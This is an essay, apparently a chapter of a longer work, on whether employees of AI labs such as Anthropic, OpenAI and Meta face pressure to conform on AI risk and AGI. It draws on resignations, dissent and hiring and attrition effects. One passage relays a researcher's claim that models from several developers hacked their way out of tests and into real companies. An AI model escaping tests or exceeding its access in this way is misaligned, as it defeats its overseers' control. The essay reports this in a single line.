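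It is disputed how uniform these beliefs are. In November 2026 Axios, citing several unnamed sources, reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should one day surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of a later Axios story, reports Amodei's reply that the earlier report had confused handing over government, which he opposes, with letting AI do particular jobs such as driving a car. If the sources are right, many employees hold a view that their chief executive publicly rejects, which suggests that they do not simply defer to him.

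### Sharma's letter and the dropped pledge

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*. He resigned in February 2026 in a two-page letter that he posted on X. According to Gizmodo, the letter described how difficult he had often found it for people to act on their values. He had noticed this in himself, in wider society and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* adds that he was worried about several "interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, and planned to study poetry.

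Sharma's remarks about pressure to set aside what matters most deserve attention because he was a head of safety research. But he didn't tie the pressure to a particular decision, so an outsider can't tell whether he had opposed something and lost, or had grown tired of compromises that any large company makes. He also didn't claim that anyone had punished him. Anthropic didn't respond when Gizmodo asked for comment.

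Later that month Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it should have before it moves to more dangerous models. The new version dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Little is publicly known about how staff reacted. Sharma had already resigned, so his letter wasn't a response to the new policy's publication.

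The change affects someone like the engineer, whatever her colleagues thought of it. If the company has firmly promised to stop, an employee who asks for a halt is asking it to follow its own rule, and Burris's findings suggest that managers will respond better to this than to a challenge. Without the promise, she has to argue that a halt is wise in this case, against people who can cite competition from a rival.

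Anthropic had also restricted what some people could say after leaving. The *‘Anthropic’ directory* on gwern.net lists a LessWrong discussion titled "On Anthropic Lifetime NDAs & Non-Disparagements". In 2024, shortly after the scandal over OpenAI's exit papers, Anthropic admitted that it had used non-disparagement terms with some departing employees and said it would drop them. That made it easier for former staff to criticize the company, but confidentiality agreements might still prevent them from revealing their evidence, such as a test result that convinced them a release was reckless. Vendrov, writing two years later, still chose his stories partly to respect the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he had signed.

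### Why Jacob Coxon resigned

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives".

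Coxon had worked at both companies, which few people making this comparison have, and he criticized them for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. His view that Anthropic's staff were more aware of the danger gives some support to the fifth premise, but he still rejected the conclusion.

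The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake, and that he thought private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone. Calcalist reports his view that avoiding a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also appealed to researchers at the labs, asking whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions.

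The next day Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried about the future, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. This is the nearest thing to an insider's report of Packer's finding that committed members become less critical of their own group when they think about a rival one. However, Coxon was describing how the company justified its pace, and he didn't say that fear of rivals had kept him or anyone else quiet.

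Coxon is a credible witness in some respects. He gave up money by leaving two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and he criticised OpenAI just as publicly while still holding shares in it. His resignation is good evidence that an employee worried about safety could find the race argument unconvincing. But he spent only four months at Anthropic, a short time to learn how a company handles objections, and he didn't report raising one and meeting with hostility, so his case is weak evidence about what happens to employees who voice such doubts at work.

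Anthropic hadn't issued a statement about Coxon's resignation by the time The Next Web wrote about it. According to Soares, the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei later that month whether he believed AI could kill everyone, and Amodei replied that Coxon hadn't mainly been expressing concerns about Anthropic. Soares says Coxon disowned this account almost immediately. Soares is a hostile source, but Coxon's original post did say "neither company". If Soares has the exchange right, Amodei understated Coxon's criticism instead of answering it, but he didn't question Coxon's motives.

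### Two colleagues who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He replied publicly to Coxon the next day, writing "Jacob is correct here" and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

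Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread, stressing that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour, and that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of tests and into real companies.

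Few industries have employees who would say such things about their own product under their own names while their employer was preparing to go public. Neither man seems to have expected to lose his job for it. Colleagues who saw the posts learned that they could publicly agree with someone who had just resigned in protest. That counts against the idea that Anthropic treats all criticism as betrayal.

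These warnings count for less than they first seem to, because both men lead teams that study the dangers of AI, and those dangers are part of the company's own case. The podcaster Rob Wiblin notes that Amodei himself puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad from losing control of advanced AI, though with no ten-year limit. When Hubinger says that AI could kill everyone, he is affirming the second premise of the race argument, which an employee can do while remaining completely loyal.

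Hubinger's remark about the missing plan and Marks's mention of commercial pressure went further, since they cast doubt on the third premise. But neither man used his post to oppose a decision, such as training the next model or releasing the current one. Coxon opposed the decision to keep racing, and he did so while leaving. The three agreed about much of the danger but drew different conclusions about whether to stay.

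A better test would be whether a current employee says under her own name that Anthropic shouldn't train a particular model. Axios has reported widespread concern among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI that releasing their internal models or training stronger ones may not be safe. That comes much closer to opposing a decision, but Axios doesn't name the employees. Many lab employees did sign the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that summer, but it asked for ways to slow the whole industry, so a signer could support it without wanting her own lab to stop first.

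### The draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that, to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state AI laws, including rules on disclosure and incident reporting.

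Hashim thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties had introduced in July. The draft set no standards for the independent evaluators who would check the labs' models, and it made a dangerous model harder to stop. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a non-profit that OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, said reading it made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock, of the think tank LawAI, agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act but called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other labs had done. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces comments in which Bullock added that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse.

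Anthropic had reason to fear that, because the Trump administration had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* includes a statement from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answering the critics point by point. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and the draft would let a court halt a lab's internal use of a model, not only block its release. He also promised to rewrite the section on state laws.

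For Anthropic's staff, the secrecy may matter more than the thresholds, because an open culture of debate about risk is little help to people who haven't heard of the decision. Cimino said the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. Wiblin, who sympathised with the company's fear of the administration, complained that this had made it "very hard for insiders or outsiders to object" and urged employees to speak up now. However, companies normally negotiate with legislators in private, and it isn't known how many employees had seen the text.

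Calvin kept up his criticism, and Amodei replied on 21 October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists Calvin's complaints, which included the bill, $500 billion of deals for computing power and the dropped promise to pause. Amodei wrote that he believed Calvin's comments came from a "constructive, honest place", and that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost daily. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. He then listed sacrifices it had made for safety, such as delaying Mythos and strictly limiting biological questions. He thought these far outweighed Calvin's list, although a good record on other matters doesn't show that the bill was sound.

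This is close to the opposite of treating criticism as disloyalty, and employees could see their chief executive doing it. Calvin doesn't work for Amodei, however, and Amodei wrote that a good fraction of what Calvin criticised followed from Anthropic's "basic theory of change", its belief that it must be at the frontier to make the industry safer. The company had already agreed to rewrite the section on state laws, but an employee who wanted it to cancel the computing deals would have been asking it to give up its strategy. She could expect the company to explain the race argument politely, but not to change course. By late November the quarrel had spread well beyond the bill, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped to create it.

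## What happens to staff who doubt the prevailing view of AGI?

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks disagreed about whether to keep building, but all three warned that AI could cause human extinction. The engineer's sceptical colleague doubts that the technology is anywhere near that powerful. People tend to speak of scepticism about AGI as one opinion, but it covers at least four, and a person can hold any of them without the others:

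- AGI is not near. This weakens the race argument.
- Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, won't lead to AGI. Someone who thinks this may share the lab's goal and still believe it is spending its money on the wrong machine.
- Extinction risk shouldn't take priority over the harm AI already does. This challenges the lab's view of whom it should protect first.
- The lab's public claims don't match its research. This leaves the goal alone and questions the lab's honesty.

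### A dispute about timing at a small non-profit

One of the most detailed accounts of doubting that AGI is near comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley. MIRI did mathematical research on making advanced AI safe and never trained a frontier model. Its staff mixed socially with those of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. Jessica Taylor turned down a better-paid job at Google to work at MIRI, where she was a researcher from 2015 to 2017.

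Taylor (2021) recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that in early 2017 a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AGI was 5 to 15 years away. MIRI's leaders also came to expect it sooner, but Taylor didn't. She writes that people made "quite a lot of effort" to convince her that AGI was coming soon and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in general terms. Someone in the community told her that to doubt that AGI was coming soon, she must think she reasoned better than Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and best-known thinker.

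It was ordinary to respond to Taylor's doubt by trying to convince her that AGI was near. The remark about Yudkowsky compared her standing with his instead of addressing the doubt. The warning about endangering the world is harder to classify, because the people who gave it may have sincerely believed it. But anyone who believes it has a reason to keep a sceptic quiet, however good the sceptic's evidence is. When Taylor wanted to publish a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, people discouraged her, saying that a real discussion of the subject would make AI arrive sooner.

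Secrecy made the doubt harder to test. Taylor says that MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone on a secret project to reveal that it existed. In a second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), she argues that MIRI withheld the information staff and donors needed to judge its claims, saying it was dangerous, and also withheld what they needed to judge that danger. If so, leaders didn't have to defend their view to sceptics, who lacked the information to refute it.

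Taylor also recalls the head of CFAR objecting that a critic of MIRI was causing someone there to "downvote Eliezer in his head", which would leave the community unsure who its leaders were. This is close to a complaint about disloyalty, although the CFAR head said years later that she had been worried about one-sided criticism.

Nate Soares, the critic of Anthropic's race argument, ran MIRI at the time. He replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misconstrued several of their conversations. She remembered him telling her that the pieces needed to build AGI probably already existed and that she could work out how to assemble them. As he remembered it, she had argued that AGI wouldn't arrive in their lifetimes, and he answered that nobody could be confident of that without positive knowledge. He then said in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing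 ideas were already in print. Taylor amended her post after he objected. If his memory is right, he answered her doubt with a fairly good argument.

Soares also broadly endorsed the recollections of another former colleague, who agreed that MIRI's leaders repeatedly tried to persuade staff that AGI was near. The colleague saw nothing sinister in this, because the leaders believed it and thought the work would go better if the whole team took it seriously. The colleague didn't remember any rule against knowing roughly what others were doing. Soares traced the privacy rules to researchers who wanted to do some work in private. Taylor remembered hearing the rule from leadership at a meeting and complaining about it, and she thinks MIRI may have changed it afterwards.

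People also disagree about what caused Taylor's psychotic episode in October 2017. She believes that the secrecy and the talk of enormous stakes contributed to it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger from the same community, mainly blamed drugs and a circle of MIRI's critics to which she belonged. He qualified this after talking to the circle's central figure, who disagreed with him. Taylor attributes only a small minority of the influences on her psychosis to that person, and lists discussions with other friends among the rest. Outsiders can't settle the cause, but her state of mind affects how reliably her sense of threat reflected the real danger. She feared at the time that a MIRI executive might have her killed, and now attributes that fear partly to a cognitive error.

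In the comments on her second post, collected under *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, one reader complained that she presented inferences about other people's motives as facts, and Soares wrote that many of her claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". The most reliable parts of her account are therefore the ones her former colleagues accept: MIRI's leaders thought AGI was near, pressed this view on staff who doubted it, and became more secretive. That amounts to conformity pressure, but whether anyone treated her as disloyal depends on disputed memories of private conversations. Her account also doesn't show that she was right about AGI, because the range the researcher was promoting in 2017 ends in 2032, which is still some years away.

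### Betting on a different kind of AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, wants to build highly capable AI but thinks language models are a dead end. He held this unorthodox view in a very senior job for much of his time at Meta. According to Fortune (2025), he spent twelve years there, five as founding director of its AI research lab and seven as chief AI scientist.

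In 2025 Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI, which labels AI training data, and put its young founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence division. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Meta was also turning towards more powerful language models. On 18 November LeCun confirmed he was leaving to start his own company.

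Capacity's *AI godfather blasts Zuckerberg* reports that LeCun told the Financial Times Meta's culture had become "LLM-pilled" (sold on large language models) and unwilling to explore alternatives. He said his "integrity as a scientist" wouldn't let him go along. He also said of Wang's promotion, "You don't tell a researcher what to do." Landymore's account of the same interview, *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*, focuses mostly on LeCun's strained relations with Zuckerberg and Wang. Both accounts could be true, because a scientist who thinks his company has chosen the wrong method will probably dislike taking orders from the person it hired to pursue that method. LeCun also had a financial interest in describing Silicon Valley as "completely hypnotized" by the current models, because he was hoping to raise €500 million for a company based on his alternative.

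Meta had a reasonable case too. A company that wants to catch up in language models will naturally choose a leader who believes in them, and the models have kept improving since LeCun left, although this doesn't show that they will lead to AGI. Meta had also kept him as chief scientist for years while he publicly criticised the method it was spending heavily on. When he announced his departure, he thanked Meta's leaders for supporting his research and said the company would be a partner of his new venture. They don't seem to have regarded him as a traitor, but he had lost his influence over Meta's direction and could see that he wouldn't get it back.

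Jerry Tworek was much closer to the mainstream. According to Core Memory, a podcast that interviewed him shortly after he left OpenAI in January 2026, he joined in 2019, when the company had about thirty employees. He later led the development of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, so he understood the main programme. In a memo quoted in TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026), he told colleagues that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

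A dispute over the direction of research was apparently behind Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI. Zeff, in *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*, cites sources who said the company had sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, against Tworek. A lab has limited computing power, and someone has to decide how to use it. If Pachocki preferred one research plan to another, he was doing his job, and his choice doesn't imply that he thought less of Tworek's commitment.

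Tworek's own explanation concerns the whole industry more than any one boss. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports him saying that companies must keep proving they have the best model to hold on to users and justify their spending on chips. He also says that teams have fixed responsibilities, so research that needs several teams is hard to arrange, and that pay is so high that researchers look for quick successes rather than risk their jobs on an idea that may fail.

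Staff who doubt the prevailing view of AGI can face pressure to conform even when nobody is hostile to them. Suppose a sceptic is working on an idea with a one-in-ten chance of success, while a colleague is making a small improvement to the next model that will almost certainly work. After a year, the colleague will probably have a result to show at review and the sceptic probably won't. A manager who is tolerant of the sceptic's views could still promote the colleague every time.

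The TechBriefly article relays a Financial Times report, citing ten current and former employees, that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. If so, Tworek may have had less trouble with OpenAI's belief in AGI than with its need for revenue, which could have led a lab without any mission to make the same choice.

### Putting present harms first

The best-known clash over present harms took place in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, was co-writing a paper later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. It argued that ever larger language models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudices from their internet training text, and drew effort away from other research. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees.

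Gebru answered with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said she would agree on a date to leave if it refused. She also wrote to an internal mailing list criticising how the company treated women and minority staff. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately. Gebru says she hadn't resigned and that Google fired her.

Google responded both to the paper's criticism and to Gebru herself. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant work, such as work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that she hadn't allowed the usual time for review. Her supporters disputed this. The message that ended her employment said that parts of her email to colleagues were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later apologised to staff because her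 departure had led some of them to question their place at the company.

Gebru has since become a prominent critic of AGI as a goal, but her 2020 quarrel with Google was about a technology that mattered to its business, not about extinction risk. The case still helps us imagine how colleagues at a mission-driven lab might treat a doubt like hers today. They could hardly accuse someone who worries about prejudice or underpaid contractors of not caring about people, but they could say that extinction would be incomparably worse than almost any present harm. They could then dismiss her objection without examining it or questioning her loyalty.

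### Unwelcome findings in economics

Tom Cunningham, who co-authored OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT, left the company's economic research team in September 2025 and now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to sources cited by WIRED and relayed in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other team member had also left in recent months.

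WIRED's sources said that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing research on the economic damage AI might do, such as the jobs it could replace (Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad light* repeats the phrase). CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) summarises the company's reply that it had only expanded what the team worked on. These accounts could both be true, since a team can take on more subjects and still rarely get papers on one of them released.

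To settle whether OpenAI delayed studies because they made AI look bad, someone would have to list the studies the team finished and check whether the unfavorable ones took longer to appear. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this, so outsiders can't rule out that the company held back some work because it was weak. Economists also disagree widely about AI and jobs, so an honest manager might ask for stronger evidence before publishing an alarming forecast, although he should ask for the same before publishing a cheerful one.

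Some evidence from the following year supports OpenAI. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) describes a report in which the company disclosed no correlation between a firm's use of AI and its revenue per employee, and included a graph showing that total business use had gone flat between about October and December 2025. A company that suppressed everything unflattering would have left these out. But OpenAI's finance chief promoted the report online by highlighting how much early-career employees used AI, and Fortune had to look for the awkward results. The report also came out after the bad publicity about Cunningham's departure, which may have made OpenAI more careful to include them. And a finding that AI hasn't yet raised revenue is a different kind of bad news from a finding that it will put people out of work.

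A committed employee could easily make Cunningham's complaint without doubting AGI at all. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy has a particularly strong reason to want the public to hear about job losses. So Cunningham's is the easiest of the four doubts to present as loyalty to the mission, though acting on it may also hurt the company most in the short term.

LeCun gave another example of a lab overstating its results. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he admitted the benchmark scores Meta published for Llama 4, its flagship language model of April 2025, were misleading. He said this publicly as he was leaving Meta, some months after the model came out. The timing suggests that outsiders may have to wait for a resignation to learn such things, though it doesn't show that Meta had stopped him from speaking earlier.

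### What sceptics lose, and what the safety-worried lose

Sceptics aren't obviously worse off for resources than staff who worry about safety, since both can lose people and computing power. Leike's team struggled to get computing power and OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, while Tworek concluded that the research he wanted to do was too hard to pursue there.

The difference in standing is larger. By warning that the model may be dangerous, the engineer implies that her colleagues have built something powerful. Many of them will find that flattering as well as alarming, and they can admire her for caring too much about their shared cause. The sceptic who says the model will never amount to AGI implies that they have given up evenings, and perhaps better jobs, for a mistake. They have no similar reason to admire him unless the lab values an internal critic for keeping its forecasts realistic.

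A staff member who becomes convinced that language models are a dead end may lose his reason for being at the lab, because every project there looks like a step in the wrong direction. An engineer who loses an argument about a launch still has a purpose at work, since there will be another model to test. The doubter could stay because he thinks the products are useful anyway, or for the salary, and plenty of people do good work on such terms. But he would have trouble saying so at a lab that promotes people partly for their belief in its mission.

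A safety researcher who disagrees with her lab can move to another. Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, moved to Anthropic, according to the TechBriefly article that covers Tworek's exit. Leike had made the same move. But a researcher who doubts language models altogether would find much the same programme at most of the other big labs. LeCun could try to raise half a billion euros. An ordinary engineer who can't do that can return to a university or take a job elsewhere in the software industry, usually for less money and with far fewer chips.

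Resigning is easier in one respect for a sceptic than for an engineer who fears a catastrophe. Hirschman's argument implies that leaving the lab wouldn't protect her from it. The sceptic doesn't expect a catastrophe, so he can resign and forget about the lab.

### When losing the argument becomes something worse

A lab can reject a sceptic's project without treating him as disloyal. On the available evidence, LeCun and Tworek lost arguments about the direction of research, and no manager questions their commitment in either account.

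A useful test is to compare a sceptic and a believer whose ideas are equally unusual, need the same amount of computing power and have the same chance of success. If the lab refuses both, it dislikes risk. If it funds only the believer, it is probably judging them on what they think about AGI. A lab could run a rough version of this test by removing the names and the opening paragraphs about AGI from a year's proposals before ranking them.

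Repeatedly refusing chips to researchers who pursue alternatives to language models can do damage even where nobody questions their loyalty. An alternative that never gets enough chips will produce few results, and managers can then cite the lack of results as a reason to keep refusing. The prevailing view would then look better supported each year even if it were wrong. It was fair of Soares to ask Taylor for positive knowledge that AGI was far away, but a sceptic can supply it only if he has the means to look for it and permission to publish what he finds.

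### Why fewer sceptics tell their stories

Far fewer accounts come from sceptics than from people who left because they feared the technology, and the best-known sceptics aren't typical employees. LeCun is one of the most famous scientists in his field, and Tworek was a vice president. Their experience is little guide to how a lab would treat a thirty-year-old engineer who thinks the company is overexcited about AGI.

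Staff who doubt the prevailing view of AGI probably stay quiet partly because they have less reason to speak. Someone who thinks her former employer may cause human extinction feels a duty to warn the public, while someone who thinks it is wasting investors' money may leave that to the investors. A warning of extinction also makes a better headline than a complaint about research priorities. And a sceptic who still holds shares in the lab would be publicly arguing that they are overvalued.

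There may also be few sceptics to hear from. People who doubt AGI are less likely to apply to a lab that exists to build it, and rapid recent progress has presumably persuaded some doubters. Others may be comfortable where they are, since one current employee has reported that many OpenAI staff hold no strong views on AI risk. A programmer who likes his job and never thinks about AGI would have no dispute to write an essay about when he left, even if his colleagues had been willing to hear his opinion.

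## Do people conform, or do those who disagree leave?

Sceptics may be hard to find at frontier labs because few of them joined or stayed, and the same could be true of people who worry about safety. If all ten people in a launch meeting approve a release, they may be afraid to object. It is also possible that the lab never hired anyone who would object, or that those people left last year.

### How a lab could become unanimous

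In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post on the forum LessWrong, AI alignment researcher Vojta Kovarik gives a simplified example of a company that must either take a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world or accept the certain loss of 20 per cent of its market share. A company that cares only about money would take the risk, because the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy. Kovarik asks how the company could do so even if nearly every employee would rather lose the market share.

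One way is selective hiring. Suppose applicants' guesses about the danger vary widely, and the company hires only those whose guess is low enough to accept the gamble. All its employees then sincerely but wrongly believe the gamble is safe enough. Nobody has to plan this, because an interviewer who looks for enthusiasm may screen out worried applicants without noticing. The company could also end up hiring people too shy to object.

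Staff may also lack the information they need to object. The engineer knows about her strange scores, a second team knows that the model can recognise a test, and a third knows that a customer plans to give the model access to a power station. Nobody sees the whole danger if the three teams never talk.

Money gives people a reason to stay and keep quiet. An engineer whose shares vest in March might wait until April to raise a risky objection, and OpenAI's former exit agreements gave people a financial reason to keep quiet even after they left. Kovarik also describes a coordination problem that is a form of conformity pressure. If the company would replace anyone who refuses with someone who complies, refusing seems pointless. He thinks people should refuse anyway, because finding a replacement takes time and the new person will probably be less skilled.

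Kovarik offers these mechanisms as proof that a company could behave this way, and says he doesn't know which of them matter most in practice.

### What an OpenAI employee thinks is happening

One reply came from leogao, who writes as an OpenAI employee and is presumably Leo Gao, a researcher there. He thinks selective hiring is "very real", because many people who fear extinction from AI refuse to join OpenAI. He says those who do join and care a lot often leave, largely because of stress. He knows of only one person whom OpenAI arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, and he considers that case complicated. By his account, most of the others left because they felt sidelined or unhappy.

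He gives less weight to some of Kovarik's other mechanisms. Teams in a big company lose touch without anyone planning it, and he doubts that better information would make many more people worry. He guesses that very capable people who care mainly about money leave after a few years, to retire or start a company. Many of the senior people who remain want to achieve something great in their field, or just like writing code.

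leogao guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff don't take extinction from AGI seriously, and that probably most don't really take AGI seriously either. Another reader found this "insane", given what the heads of the labs say in public, and asked whether a taboo kept colleagues from discussing it. leogao replied that no taboo was necessary, because for most people "their job is just a job", and they care more about their families and whether their colleagues are pleasant. He doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and groups of recruits from Google or Amazon had brought their old companies' cultures with them.

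These are one person's guesses, and colleagues who hide their worries would also look indifferent to Leo Gao. But he has no obvious wish to excuse them. In July 2026 he signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter with a comment that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" (reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). He could publish this under his own name as an OpenAI employee, which also gives some support to his claim that there is no taboo, although the company had endorsed the letter by then.

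Several readers disagreed with leogao's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. One objected that indifference may be normal at Amazon but wasn't OpenAI's starting point, because many people there had strong opinions about the stakes and left. If a company's reputation keeps worried people from applying, and those already inside feel sidelined, this reader thought the company had obviously filtered them out. leogao and this critic largely agree on what happened, but the critic holds the company responsible. The critic has a point, because employees rarely feel sidelined unless a manager has decided to fund something else.

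Another reader asked what would happen to someone who worked consistently on extinction risk without improving the company's models or making its current products safer. leogao had already conceded that alignment research gets a "huge boost" at OpenAI if it improves capabilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in a product.

A third reader thought Kovarik had underrated sincere agreement. Many employees accept the race argument, and the reader wasn't sure it was wrong, but was worried that staff at so many different companies believe it. If the staff of two rival labs each think their own lab is more careful, at least one group is mistaken, even if nobody pressured either group to believe it.

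### Three years of departures

Departures alone can change a lab's average opinion a great deal. Take a lab with 1,000 staff, 300 of them worried about safety. Suppose 30 per cent of the worried staff and 10 per cent of the rest leave each year, the lab hires nobody, and nobody changes their mind. (These figures are invented.)

| | Worried | Not worried | Total | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
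| Start | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |
| After one year | 210 | 630 | 840 | 25% |
| After two years | 147 | 567 | 714 | 21% |
| After three years | 103 | 510 | 613 | 17% |

After three years, about 103 worried staff (300 × 0.7³) and about 510 others (700 × 0.9³) remain. A manager who surveyed the staff at the start and the end would find that the share of worried people had nearly halved, and might conclude that the lab's safety work had reassured people.

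The overall rate of departure in this example, which leaves 71 per cent of the staff after two years, is realistic. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, for people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Two years after joining, 67 per cent of OpenAI's hires and 80 per cent of Anthropic's were still there. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that young, fairly small companies are hard to assess this way.

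The more important assumption, that worried people leave three times as fast as the rest, has little evidence behind it. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that 14 of about 30 safety researchers, nearly half, left OpenAI in 2024. But OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team that year, and safety researchers aren't the only staff who worry.

Real labs also hire, often very quickly. Suppose nobody leaves the lab, but it doubles in size each year for two years and only one in ten new employees is worried. It would then have 600 worried people among 4,000, or 15 per cent. That is an even smaller share than after three years of departures, although the number of worried people would have doubled.

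Moves between labs could have a similar effect. According to SignalFire's data, engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. If worried engineers are especially likely to make this move, OpenAI's staff will become less worried and Anthropic's more so, and each lab will look more united. The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" fit this pattern. thezvi reproduces an estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed within a day, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's chief executive had also signed, which probably encouraged his staff, and engineers may have moved to Anthropic simply because it was growing fast.

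### When pressure causes the departures

The example doesn't explain why the worried staff leave so quickly. If they would leave at the same 10 per cent rate as everyone else without conformity pressure, 219 of them would remain after three years, instead of 103. In that case, pressure would have driven out about 116 people, even though nobody at the lab had changed their mind or pretended to. Kovarik similarly argues in a footnote that a company doesn't need to fire people who recognise a risk if it underfunds them or develops a culture in which they leave on their own.

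Departures can also increase the pressure on those who remain. If the engineer meets with nine colleagues chosen at random, the chance that none of them shares her worry is about 4 per cent at the start and about 19 per cent after three years. She would more often be without an ally, even if her former allies had left for better pay. In Asch's experiments, having a single ally greatly reduced conformity. If she resigns because she finds the meetings unbearable, the next worried person will be even more isolated.

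Some lab staff who worry about AI's dangers stay, while others leave. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed with current and former lab staff. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, but stays because he believes his work directly reduces the risk, and says he would leave if he didn't. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. If this difference is typical, the worried people who stay will mostly be those who think a lab is a good place to reduce the danger. They may still object to a launch, but they are less likely to object to the lab's whole strategy.

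### Telling the explanations apart

A lab can't learn much from counting how many people object in meetings, because nearly all these explanations predict that few will. The explanations differ in their other predictions.

| Main explanation | What the lab should find |
|---|---|
| Staff hide their doubts | More worry in anonymous answers than in signed ones |
| Worried staff leave | Each person's answers stay much the same, but the worried leave sooner |
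| The lab hires people who don't worry | New staff are less worried on their first day than earlier recruits were |
| Pay keeps people quiet | More objections after people's shares vest or they sell them |
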